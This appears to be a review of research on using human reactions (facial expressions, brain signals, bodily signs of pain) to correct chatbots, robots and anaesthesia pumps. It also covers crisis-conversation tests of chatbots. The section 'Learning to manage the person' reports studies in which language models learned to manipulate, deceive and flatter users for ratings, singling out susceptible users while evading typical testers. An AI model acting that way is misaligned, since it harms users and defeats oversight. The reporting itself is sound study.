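A chatbot that replies well at first may not continue to do so, either. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but chatbots differed widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash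 through 9.94. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

The severity of the disclosure made little difference, far less than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when users expressed an intention to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead.

How often a model repeats its recommendation to seek help is a poor measure of care by itself. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals. Once the user had changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but almost never asked about safety.

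The user in these conversations gives conflicting signals. "No thanks" explicitly signals the chatbot to stop recommending help, but the suicidal thoughts are a reason to continue. Detecting both perfectly wouldn't settle which one the chatbot should follow. The chatbot could ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, as suicide-prevention courses teach people to do, but only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked this.

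## Experiments in which human reactions correct a robot or an agent

The chatbots in these tests had to decide for themselves how to respond to a distressed user. A person's reaction can also change a machine's behaviour directly, much as a reward or a stop button does. Researchers have tried this with facial expressions, brain waves and blood flow in the brain. The learner is usually a simulated robot arm or an agent (a program that chooses actions) in a simple game.

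Few of these experiments involve distress. Suppose a coffee-making robot starts brewing with no cup in place. A customer may be surprised because it happens suddenly, and she may notice an error because she knows a cup should be there. She is distressed only if the result is unpleasant enough that she wants it to end, for example if hot coffee runs onto her hand. Otherwise she may just laugh. Distress can also occur without surprise or error, as when a physiotherapist bends a stiff knee. A detector of noticed errors might still help with oversight, since it could pick up someone's reaction to the wrong tablets before a patient swallows them. But its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would detect pain.

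### From a reaction to a correction

A machine that learns from human reactions has to detect a reaction, work out which of its actions caused it, convert it into a numerical score or a command to stop, and change its behaviour. Matching a reaction to an action is difficult because people take time to react, and by then the machine may be doing something else.

TAMER, a method that the computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, accounts for the delay in people's reactions by dividing each reaction among several of the agent's recent actions. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), the designer estimates how long people take to react. Each recent action receives a share of the reaction equal to the probability of a delay matching the time between that action and the reaction.

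Suppose the nursing-home robot fastens the sling, lifts the patient and turns her, and she grimaces during the turn. The robot counts a grimace as −1. If 30% of reactions come during the action that caused them, 60% one action later and 10% two actions later, the robot assigns −0.3 to the turn, −0.6 to the lift and −0.1 to the fastening.

The robot also keeps a running prediction of how people will react to each action in each situation. It calculates this by multiplying features of the situation, such as the speed of the lift, by weights and adding up the results. After each reaction, it adjusts the weights:

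new weight = old weight + learning rate × (credited reaction − predicted reaction) × feature

If the robot predicted a reaction of 0 to the lift, the learning rate is 0.1 and the feature is 1, the weight falls by 0.06. In the simplest version of TAMER, the robot then chooses the action with the best predicted reaction.

Dividing the blame works only if the robot varies what it does. If the sling is pinching the patient but the robot always fastens, lifts and turns in the same order, the lift will get most of the blame every time. The method also assumes that the reaction is a response to the robot, so it cannot attribute part of a grimace to an arthritic hip or the sun.

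### Learning from faces

Li and colleagues tested TAMER at a science museum in Amsterdam. They recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and kept the data from 498. The visitors pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad, while a camera recorded their faces. They gave plenty of feedback early on, but much less as training continued. That drop is a good reason to use facial expressions as feedback, since people make them without having to remember to.

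The agent learned only from the key presses. Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained software to predict from two seconds of video whether a visitor had pressed the good or the bad key. For visitors whose videos weren't used in training, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 70% for visitors who had been told that their expressions would also train the agent, 73% for those who could see the scores of friends or relatives training their own agents, and 78% when both applied. The best result therefore depended partly on people making faces deliberately.

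Li and colleagues then retrained the agents on the recordings, replacing each key press with the software's prediction from faces. In three of the four groups, the agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, they scored about 10 points, while agents that were always given the correct sign, positive or negative, scored about 20. Finishing a level was worth 100 points, so even the agents given the correct sign usually failed to finish.

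This test also left out two problems that would arise with a real robot. The software received only the moments around a key press, so it never had to detect whether a reaction had occurred. And because the agents learned from recorded facial reactions, nobody was reacting to their new behaviour.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, had tried a live version two years earlier. Their agent learns two sets of predictions, one for how people will react and one for how much reward it will eventually earn from the task itself. It chooses the action with the highest combined score:

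score = task weight × predicted task reward + human weight × predicted reaction

Most of the results for DQN-TAMER come from mazes and a taxi game with simulated people, who approved when the agent moved closer to its goal. A common alternative, adding the feedback to the task reward, helped when the feedback was immediate but did no better than using no feedback when it was delayed by a step or two. DQN-TAMER accounted for the delay and learned faster. It also kept improving after the simulated people stopped giving feedback at 30 games, whereas an agent that learned only from people got stuck.

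Arakawa and colleagues put a small robot car in a maze and pointed a camera at a real person watching it. The software scored a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad face as −1. The car learned the maze even though the software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. This was a single demonstration, and the car's wrong turns were unlikely to cause fear or sadness.

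DQN-TAMER also treats human reactions as temporary help. The weight on those reactions shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps and approaches zero. That makes sense when the designer has specified the task reward correctly and people are only speeding up the learning. It would be a serious flaw in an oversight signal, because after enough lifts the nursing-home robot would no longer respond to a grimace.

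Translating faces into emotions and emotions into rewards adds errors. People sometimes smile when they are frustrated, and DQN-TAMER would count that smile as approval. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to look for correlations between reactions and robot failures without trying to interpret each expression.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed 17 people a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. They knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that the reactions would be used to train a machine. Software measured their facial action units and head movements, and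 a neural network learned to predict the points directly from those measurements.

The reactions contained some information, but not much that people could easily use. Six members of the team watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three objects by value. On average they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 41% to 78%. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance in recordings it hadn't trained on, although it had trained on other recordings of the same people.

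Cui and colleagues then used the network with ten new people, whose facial reactions changed the taxi's behaviour as they watched. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random. Seven sessions ended with the taxi favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. This is the most convincing of the experiments with faces, because the observers were new and weren't trying to teach. But random driving is an easy standard to beat, and ten sessions are too few to estimate precisely how well the method works.

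The network also transferred to a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans and other objects for recycling. When Cui and colleagues averaged the observers' reactions, the resulting ranking of eight attempts correlated well with the true ranking (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging reduces the effect of one person's odd expression, but a robot lifting a patient usually has only one person's reactions to use. The observers also sat in a quiet room with nothing to do except watch. Cui and colleagues note that people elsewhere are often attending to their own tasks, so a robot would have to work out whether a frown is a reaction to its behavior.

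### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

An error-related potential is more closely connected to correction than a frown is, because it follows the perception of an error. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto et al., 2017), untrained volunteers watched a robot reach for one of two objects. If software detected an error-related potential, the robot switched to the other object before completing the task.

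Real-time detection was far from perfect. When the robot responded wrongly to a volunteer's brain signal, this could produce a second error-related potential. Including this second signal in a later analysis of the recordings made detection much more accurate.

With only two choices, such a robot should obey the signal only if the detector is right more often than the robot is. Suppose the detector is right 70% of the time, whether or not the robot has made a mistake. A robot that starts with the right object half the time will end up with it 70% of the time. But a robot that starts with the right object 90% of the time will also end up at 70%, because the detector makes it abandon many good choices. The same correction can therefore help a poor robot and harm a good one, as with the noisy stop signals discussed earlier.

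Learning gradually from the signal is less drastic than obeying it at once, but the designer still has to decide how much it should count. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested this with a simulated arm that had to lift an object past obstacles and carry it to a goal. The arm learned by trial and error from this reward:

total reward = task reward + weight × (0.5 − p)

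Here p is the software's estimate of the probability that a person would perceive the arm's latest action as a mistake. Before weighting, the brain signal contributes −0.3 when p is 0.8 and +0.1 when p is 0.4. The task reward depended only on success and collisions.

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
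| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

At a weight of 0.3, the arm succeeded more often than without the brain signal, but at 0.5 it did worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. The form of the reward could also make the arm too cautious. For example, if moving past the obstacles produces an average p of 0.5 and hovering in a safe place produces 0.4, then over 100 steps hovering earns 3 points more than moving at a weight of 0.3, and 5 points more at a weight of 0.5. If success is worth 4 points, the arm scores higher at the 0.5 weight by never attempting the task.

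The spreads are so large that the pattern may be partly luck. If they are standard deviations, they are close to the highest possible for these averages, so most results were near complete success or complete failure. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment five times elsewhere in the paper. If each row here also had five runs, each success rate in the middle of the table would be uncertain by almost 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 gain from the brain signal. The collision figures are even noisier. Kim and colleagues read the low number at a weight of 0.5 as a sign of safer behaviour, but three of the other weights had more collisions than the arm with no brain signal.

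A more basic problem is that the brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier study, so none of them saw the simulated arm. The paper describes feeding the recordings to the software in sequence, but doesn't explain how each recorded response was matched to what the arm was doing. If the two were unrelated, any improvement must have come from something other than human judgment, such as random rewards that encouraged the arm to explore. Kim and colleagues report faster learning with nearly every person's signals, but the experiment needs repeating with people who watch the arm.

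### Blood flow as feedback

Brain activity also changes blood flow, which a headband can measure by shining infrared light through the forehead. The method tolerates movement better than scalp electrodes do, but the signal arrives five to seven seconds late. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, tested whether this signal could show how well an agent was performing. Their 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. By design, the agents sometimes began to make bad choices.

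Software classified performance as good or bad using blood flow alone. When the same people supplied the training and test data, its F1 score was between 0.61 and 0.72, depending on the task. Guessing would score 0.50. On new people it scored between 0.44 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing overall. Also training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the average only from 0.49 to 0.55. The windows of data overlapped in time, so the scores for people included in training may be too high, as in the wristband tests described earlier.

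Some participants said watching the lander and Flappy Bird was boring, which could explain why the signal was weak. This also raises doubts about using the signal for oversight, because people who supervise a reliable machine will be bored most of the time, and the signal may be weakest when a rare mistake occurs.

That study didn't train an agent, but a follow-up did. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people to help a simulated arm learn to pick up a cube. They tried the signal in several ways. Learning improved most when they used it to adjust the agent's estimates of how good each action was. It improved a little when they used the signal to decide which past experiences the agent should study more often. Adding the signal to the reward, as Kim and colleagues had done, made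 almost no difference.

Santaniello and colleagues used two good controls. They gave a comparison agent the same recorded robot movements without the brain signal, so the extra experience can't explain the gain. They also corrupted the software's output at random, and the gain shrank towards zero as they added noise. This is better evidence than Kim and colleagues have that the content of the signal matters.

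However, the software had learned from all the participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for a new person. It had also learned to predict whether the robot's action was close to optimal as judged by other programs that could already do the task. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that a participant might have judged the action differently. If someone preferred a slower, gentler robot, the training would treat that preference as a mistake. The robot also has little need for the headband when a program can already judge each action.

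### Spotting errors from the people nearby

Detecting whether something has gone wrong is simpler than teaching the robot what to do. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people ten videos of robot failures, such as a robot falling over while playing football, ten of human failures and ten in which nothing went wrong. Participants wore a neckband with cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below, and software reconstructed the whole expression from this footage. An ordinary webcam recorded them from the front. The table shows how accurately the best systems identified whether the 25 people with usable data were reacting to a failure.

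| Input | New people | Same person, after training on 5% of their data |
|---|---|---|
| Expression reconstructed from the neckband | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Facial features from the webcam | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| Raw video from the neckband | 53.0% | – |
| Raw video from the webcam | 51.5% | – |

About 58% of the samples showed no reaction to a failure, so software that always answered "no failure" would be right more often than either system that used raw video. The best result on new people is only eight percentage points above this 58% baseline.

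The second column looks much better, and Parreira and colleagues take it as a sign that a robot could adapt to its owner after a short calibration. But they chose the 5% at random from the whole session. At 12 frames a second, that is one frame every 1.7 seconds on average, so most test samples probably came within a second of a training sample from the same video. That probably inflated the scores, as in the wristband tests. Calibrating on some videos and testing on others would be a fairer check.

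Since 2024, a yearly competition called ERR@HRI has compared methods for detecting robot errors. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) used sessions in which 23 people talked to a robotic well-being coach. Entrants had to detect the robot's mistakes, breakdowns in the conversation and the user's awkwardness. Of the three, awkwardness is the closest to distress.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Stiber and colleagues, 2025) used data from 42 people who talked to a robot or a voice assistant, for example to plan a day trip. It describes two tasks. One was to detect errors, in which the robot or assistant departed from its intended behaviour, such as by failing to answer. The other was to detect when users interrupted to correct it. The organisers' own detector, which used faces, head movements and speech, found 39.5% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms on the test set. Together with its F1 score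 of 0.24, these figures imply that it caught about 34 of 86 errors, so roughly one alarm in six was correct. If the test conversations were of average length, a false alarm occurred about every 70 seconds.

The organisers' system caught 29% of interruptions and raised 97 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 was real. This is surprisingly poor, since an interruption is usually a deliberate signal that anyone in the room would notice. The system still classified 97% of three-second windows correctly, but interruptions were so rare that a system that never raised an alarm would have scored about the same. Two teams beat the organisers' system on each task.

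The 2026 competition used webcam recordings that people made at home, with uncontrolled lighting and camera angles. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, report that the organisers' system had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 50.4% at detecting whether someone was watching a failure, compared with 50% for guessing. The system labelled most videos "failure", which was the correct label for 87% of all the videos.

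In the other main task, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Software then tried to infer each prediction from about two seconds of video of the person's face. If this worked, a robot might stop before doing harm, whereas most reactions come too late for that. The organisers' system had an AUROC of 0.564, only slightly better than guessing. Three teams entered working systems, and each beat the organisers in at least one task.

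A system that combines reactions with other information may be more practical. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes one that uses facial action units, speech, user feedback and the context of the error. In live tests, it detected errors faster than a reactive approach, and users preferred it. Because it uses several kinds of information, its success doesn't show that faces alone would be enough.

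Reactions are harder to interpret in public. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people ordering from it. It sometimes forgot the cup or the coffee capsule, or left a finished cup in the machine. People laughed in response to 35% of the 43 errors, but they also laughed at other times in 33% of the 39 visits. They spoke in response to 49% of errors, and at other times in 54% of visits. A typical visit lasted more than five minutes and errors were much shorter, so laughter and talk were probably more frequent around errors. But friends, phones and passers-by also made people react, and groups reacted more than people on their own.

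Few of these customers were probably distressed, since the robot corrected its planned errors and they got their coffee. Their speech was more informative than their laughter because some people said what had gone wrong. For physical safety, Stiber and colleagues used a much simpler system. If a camera detected a hand in the robot's workspace, the robot paused and asked the person to move it. The system didn't have to distinguish whether the person was surprised, amused or hurt.

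### Rehabilitation robots and pain

A robot for physical rehabilitation would need to respond to pain itself. Suppose an exoskeleton (a powered frame worn on the body) bends a patient's knee after an operation and adjusts to how much pain it estimates she is in. It can't simply minimise pain, because the least painful exercise is usually none at all. Its designers would have to put a price on pain, as in this simple rule:

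value = degrees of movement gained − weight × estimated pain

Suppose a full bend would gain 10 degrees at a pain of 6 out of 10, and a half bend would gain 6 degrees at a pain of 2. With a weight of 0.5 on pain, the full bend scores 7 and the half bend 5, so the machine bends the knee fully. With a weight of 1.5, they score 1 and 3, so it chooses the half bend. With a weight of 4, both scores are negative, so it doesn't move the knee. The last setting would produce the fewest signs of pain, but it might leave the knee permanently stiff.

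The weight depends on how much she values walking normally again and how much pain she will accept to get there, so the machine can't learn it from her face. She could set it herself or with a physiotherapist.

Exercise would also make the pulse and skin readings harder to interpret. A trial on healthy volunteers could show that the exoskeleton moves safely and responds when its pain estimate rises, but not that the estimate tracks the pain of an injured knee. Testing that would require patients who are in pain and can rate it, and a comparison with a machine that they control with a button. Researchers would also need to measure how well the knees recovered, because a machine that patients find comfortable may do too little. Systems that adjust painkillers under anaesthesia can at least change the dose without abandoning the operation.

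### Learning to manage the person

The agents in all these experiments could do little to influence the person watching them. The simulated arm, for example, couldn't persuade an observer to overlook its mistakes. A language model has more ways to influence people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive some of these users when this earned better ratings than helping them.

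A model could also learn to identify and manipulate susceptible users while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. Someone who tested the model with typical users would probably find nothing wrong. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people. But a related problem has since appeared in a product, a GPT-4o update that flattered users and that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the reward that was keeping flattery in check.

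These ratings were explicit, so the difficulty did not come from misreading them. A model trained to reduce signs of distress would have a similar incentive. It would be rewarded for solving a user's problem, but also for reassuring her that there was no problem or changing the subject until she calmed down.

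## Clinical trials of machines guided by signs of pain under anaesthesia

Some hospitals have already connected a bodily signal to a machine that acts on it. A patient under general anaesthesia can't complain or press a button, but her heart and sweat glands still react when the surgeon cuts. In a closed-loop system, software reads those reactions and changes the rate at which a pump gives her an opioid painkiller. Unlike the simulated arms and the car in the maze, the pump can do serious harm, because too little opioid leaves the body under stress and too much can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Once the patient wakes up, researchers can also ask her how much pain she is in.

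### How the monitors work

*Nociception Monitors in 2024* (Oulehri, Verdonck and Richebe, 2024) reviews the four most widely used monitors. The Surgical Pleth Index analyses the pulse wave in the finger, and pupillometry measures how much the pupil widens. The other two are the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and the Nociception Level index (NOL).

ANI uses only the heartbeat. The monitor calculates it as follows:

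1. Electrodes record the gaps between heartbeats for 64 seconds.
2. Software filters out the slow changes in those gaps and keeps the fast ones. The fast changes reflect the parasympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which slows the heart when the body is at rest.
3. The software converts the strength of the fast changes into a number from 0 to 100. Above 50, the parasympathetic branch predominates. Below 50, it has withdrawn, which suggests that the patient needs more painkiller.
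4. The monitor displays two averages of these numbers, one over 120 seconds and one over 240.

Averaging makes the index steadier but slower to respond. Suppose a patient's readings drop from 70 to 30 at the first cut. The two-minute average would take one minute to fall to 50, and the four-minute average would take two minutes. In practice both would take longer, because each reading covers 64 seconds.

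NOL comes from the finger clip described earlier, which combines pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. The score also runs from 0 to 100, but higher numbers are worse. *The perioperative brain–heart–immune axis* warns against treating such indices as interchangeable, because they use different signals and formulas.

According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for PMD-200*, the US regulator's summary of its review of the NOL monitor, a reading above 25 for more than a minute may mean that the patient needs more painkiller, but how far it exceeds 25 doesn't indicate how much to give. In the maker's tests, the monitor met targets of 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. *Influence of Nociception Level Monitor (NOL)-Guided Analgesic Delivery on Perioperative Course* (Malachauskiene, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites lower figures of 73% sensitivity and 80% specificity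 for a threshold of 20.

The clip doesn't work on everyone. Ruemmler, Moravenova and colleagues (2024), in *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery*, used it on 40 people having brain tumours removed and had to discard the data from five. The main causes were irregular heartbeats, very small hands and severe obesity. They also put the delay between a painful stimulus and an adequate reading at 30 to 90 seconds.

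### The Lille controller

Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, tested a pump controlled by ANI on adults having burns cut away and skin grafted at the University Hospital of Lille. They randomly assigned 26 patients to the automatic pump and 26 to manual dosing. Remifentanil is an opioid that wears off within minutes, so a machine can correct a poor dose quickly.

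The controller has two tiers of rules. The first protects the patient's circulation, because opioids can slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Its rules can only reduce or stop the infusion, and they override the second tier, which uses ANI to adjust the dose.

| Tier | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systolic blood pressure below 80 mmHg, or pulse below 45 | Stop the opioid |
| 1 | Systolic pressure between 80 and 100 mmHg and falling | Cut the rate in proportion to the fall |
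| 2 | Two-minute ANI below 50 and falling fast | Give a ten-second burst |
| 2 | Four-minute ANI below 50 and falling | Raise the rate by 0.01 µg/kg/min |
| 2 | Four-minute ANI above 75 and rising | Lower the rate by 0.01 µg/kg/min |

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. When the four-minute average is between 50 and 75, the controller makes the same small adjustments if the index is drifting away from the middle of the range. It waits at least ten seconds between changes.

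The proportional cut follows this formula:

new rate = old rate × [1 − (previous pressure − current pressure) / (previous pressure − 80)]

If the pump is giving 0.20 µg/kg/min and the patient's systolic pressure falls from 100 to 90, halfway to the limit of 80, the pump halves the rate to 0.10. It does this even if ANI indicates strong nociception at the same moment.

The second tier can't lower the rate below 0.10 µg/kg/min, however relaxed the patient seems. The FDA's summary on NOL similarly advises staff to always maintain some painkiller, even when the reading is calm, because the index can't predict a painful stimulus.

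Staff supervised the controller throughout. They set the dose by hand until surgery began, and the screen then showed them the pulse, blood pressure and both ANI averages. They could switch off the automatic mode at any time. An engineer stood by in case the software malfunctioned, but it never did. The anaesthetists interrupted the automatic mode in 9 of the 26 patients, each time to give an extra dose of opioid because the patient was reacting to the surgery and they judged that the controller had not given enough.

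### Results in Lille

The automatic group received about 18% less opioid than the manual group, with a median of 0.125 µg/kg/min against 0.152. Hureau and colleagues were surprised to find any reduction and thought it might be too small to matter clinically.

The controller may also have contributed little to the difference. The automatic group's anaesthesia lasted longer, typically 89 minutes rather than 81. Multiplying the median rates by these times gives totals of roughly 11.1 and 12.3 µg/kg. The two groups started on different schedules, and the automatic group's included an opening dose of 1 µg/kg. A modest difference between the opening doses could therefore explain much of the gap of about 1.2 µg/kg, although Hureau and colleagues doubted that the schedules had biased the result.

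ANI also had limited influence on the total dose. Over 89 minutes, the opening dose and the minimum rate alone would average about 0.11 µg/kg/min, nearly 90% of what the typical patient in the automatic group received.

Hureau and colleagues measured how long each patient's pulse or blood pressure was at least 20% above its usual level, or was dangerously low. More than half of the patients in each group had no such episode, so the median over all patients would be zero in both groups. Among patients who had an episode, the median was 4.2% of the operation for the 12 in the automatic group and 19.4% for the 8 in the manual group. This comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, since the 12 and the 8 may have been different kinds of patient.

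The automatic pump still showed some sign of better control. Episodes typically lasted one minute with it and two without it. The automatic group had two episodes of low blood pressure and none of slow pulse, compared with four and three in the manual group. These differences are encouraging, but the counts are too small to establish that the controller is safer.

Patients in the two groups reported similar pain afterwards. Fifteen minutes after they arrived in the recovery room, the median pain rating was 60 out of 100 in both groups. After an hour it was 30 in the automatic group and 40 in the manual group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups needed similar amounts of morphine.

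### A test of automation more than of the signal

The anaesthetists in the manual group also used ANI. They raised the opioid dose when the four-minute average fell below 50 and lowered it when the average rose above 70. The trial therefore compared automated and manual dosing guided by the same index. If the index were a poor measure of nociception, its errors would have affected both groups, and the machine could still have performed better by reacting more often.

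The machine changed the dose a median of 57 times per operation, compared with 7 for the anaesthetists. The extra changes didn't keep the index closer to its target, which surprised Hureau and colleagues. In both groups, the four-minute average of the index was between 50 and 70 for 46% of the time and below 50 for 15%.

The patients were also easier to monitor than many who need surgery. Hureau and colleagues excluded people with:

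- a pacemaker or an irregular heart rhythm
- a known disorder of the autonomic nervous system
- diabetes that had damaged their blood vessels
- a body mass index below 17 or above 35
- a resting pulse above 120, or systolic pressure below 75 or above 160
- an allergy to one of the trial's drugs
- a pregnancy, or a baby they were breastfeeding
- no capacity to give consent.

Several of these exclusions are unavoidable for an index based on heartbeats. A pacemaker, for example, sets the gaps between beats, so their variation no longer reflects the activity of the patient's nerves. But the exclusions would rule out many nursing-home residents, including most of those with advanced dementia. The patients in Lille had an average age of about 44.

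Hureau and colleagues disclose that Julien De Jonckheere, the engineer in the room, and Mathieu Jeanne, one of the anaesthetists, advise and own shares in the company that sells the index, ANI. The hospital developed the index. Patients didn't know which group they were in, but the anaesthetists did. The protocol specified how to adjust the dose, which limited the room for bias, though the anaesthetists still had to decide when to interrupt the controller.

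### Do the indices improve care?

Other trials come closer to testing the signal itself, because they compare staff who follow an index with staff who rely on the usual signs, mainly pulse and blood pressure. Most measure how much opioid the patient receives during surgery.

The largest analysis, *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (Snoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024), combines 38 trials with 3,412 patients. Some of these trials compared one monitor with another. The table lists its results beside those of three smaller reviews. *Nociception monitors vs. standard practice for titration of opioid administration* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 trials of several monitors. *Usefulness of analgesia nociception index for guiding intraoperative opioid administration* (Hung, Chang and colleagues, 2023) covered six trials of ANI,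 and *Does nociception level index-guided opioid administration reduce intraoperative opioid consumption?* (Karakaya, Darçın and colleagues, 2024) covered nine of NOL.

The numbers are differences in opioid dose, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means patients received less opioid when staff followed the monitor.

| Monitor | Ma and colleagues | Review of one monitor | Snoek and colleagues |
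|---|---|---|---|
| ANI | −0.23, not significant | −0.17, not significant (Hung and colleagues) | Not significant |
| NOL | −0.89, significant | −0.26, not significant (Karakaya and colleagues) | Not significant |
| Surgical Pleth Index | −0.15, not significant | – | Not significant |
| Pupillometry | −1.97, significant | – | −2.44, significant |

If doses follow bell curves, a difference of −0.26 means that a random patient in the NOL group would receive less opioid than a random patient in the other group about 57% of the time.

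The reviews differ only on NOL. Ma and colleagues included only 201 NOL patients, and their range of plausible effects, −1.70 to −0.08, barely excluded zero. Karakaya and colleagues included 519 patients and used a more cautious statistical method. They estimate that a similar new trial could find anything from a large reduction in opioid use (−1.95) to a large increase (+1.42). The evidence doesn't rule out a benefit, but the earlier positive result now looks fragile.

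Ma and colleagues also report an average of −0.71 across all monitors. This is weak evidence that nociception monitors in general reduce opioid use, because the figure depends heavily on pupillometry and the trials differed so much that an average means little. Because of such differences, *Does nociception monitor-guided anesthesia affect opioid consumption?*, a review based on a 2018 search, did not pool results from different monitors.

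The pupillometry effect of −2.44 is suspiciously large. It would mean that a random patient monitored this way received less opioid than a random control patient about 96% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with plausible values ranging from −4.35 to −0.52. Snoek and colleagues also found that patients in the pupillometry groups took longer to become ready to leave the recovery room.

### Less opioid or less pain

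Opioid use is an odd measure of whether a signal works. A good monitor would lead staff to give more opioid to patients who need it and less to those who don't, so the average dose might not change. The average might also fall because patients are getting too little.

Malachauskiene and colleagues' own trial illustrates the second possibility. It included 58 women having breast cancer surgery, with the NOL screen covered for half of them. Women whose anaesthetists could see the screen received a third less remifentanil (0.9 mg rather than 1.35 mg). But their NOL was above 27, which the trial defined as inadequate painkilling, for 10% of the operation, compared with 7% in the other group. Pain in the recovery room and symptoms three months later were similar in both groups, so the monitor apparently reduced opioid use without making the women noticeably better or worse off.

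Two trials that the FDA describes found that patients felt less pain after abdominal surgery when NOL, rather than pulse and blood pressure, guided fentanyl dosing. In one, called SOLAR, median pain on a scale of 0 to 10 was 1.6 points lower in the NOL group. In the other, Abdomi-NOL, which had 75 patients, it was 1.5 points lower. *Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia*, the published report of SOLAR, reports no difference in the total opioid dose and attributes the benefit to better timing.

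This is the best evidence in favour of such a signal, since staff who used it seem to have given the same drug to better effect. But the pooled results don't clearly confirm the benefit. Neither Snoek and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues found a meaningful difference in pain after surgery. Bornemann‐Cimenti, Lang‐Illievich and Klivinyi (2024), whose meta-analysis looked at pain after NOL-guided surgery, think the monitor may reduce this pain but the studies aren't robust enough to recommend general use. Mogianos and Persson (2026), in *The role of intraoperative real-time nociceptive monitoring in individualised anaesthesia and analgesia*, reach a similar view of nociception monitors in general and recommend using them only alongside other information.

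One of SOLAR's researchers, Albert Dahan, had received a speaker's fee from Medasense, which makes the NOL monitor. Dahan also co-wrote the review of 38 trials, which found no significant reduction in opioid use with NOL, so any bias towards the company wasn't strong enough to give that review a favourable main result. The fee is more a reason to repeat SOLAR independently than to dismiss it.

The FDA allows the monitor to be used, but has not cleared an arrangement like Lille's. It classifies NOL as an aid to clinical judgment that is "not intended to independently direct decision-making", and its order (FDA, 2026) requires the instructions for such devices to include warnings that emphasise this. No trial described here has compared an automatic pump guided by a nociception index with staff who lacked the index, which would test the signal and the automation together.

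### How a drug pump differs from a care robot

Ledowski (2019) points out in *Objective monitoring of nociception* that nociception is not a feeling, so even a perfect index of it would not detect distress. NOL also does not transfer easily to people who are awake. In Ruemmler and colleagues' brain surgery patients, average NOL peaked at 55 when staff removed the breathing tube, compared with 26 at the first incision. The patients' need for painkillers afterwards did not suggest that they had been in that much pain. They were waking up and starting to move, and the clip measures movement, among other things. Movement could also affect the readings of the woman in the sling, and so could fear.

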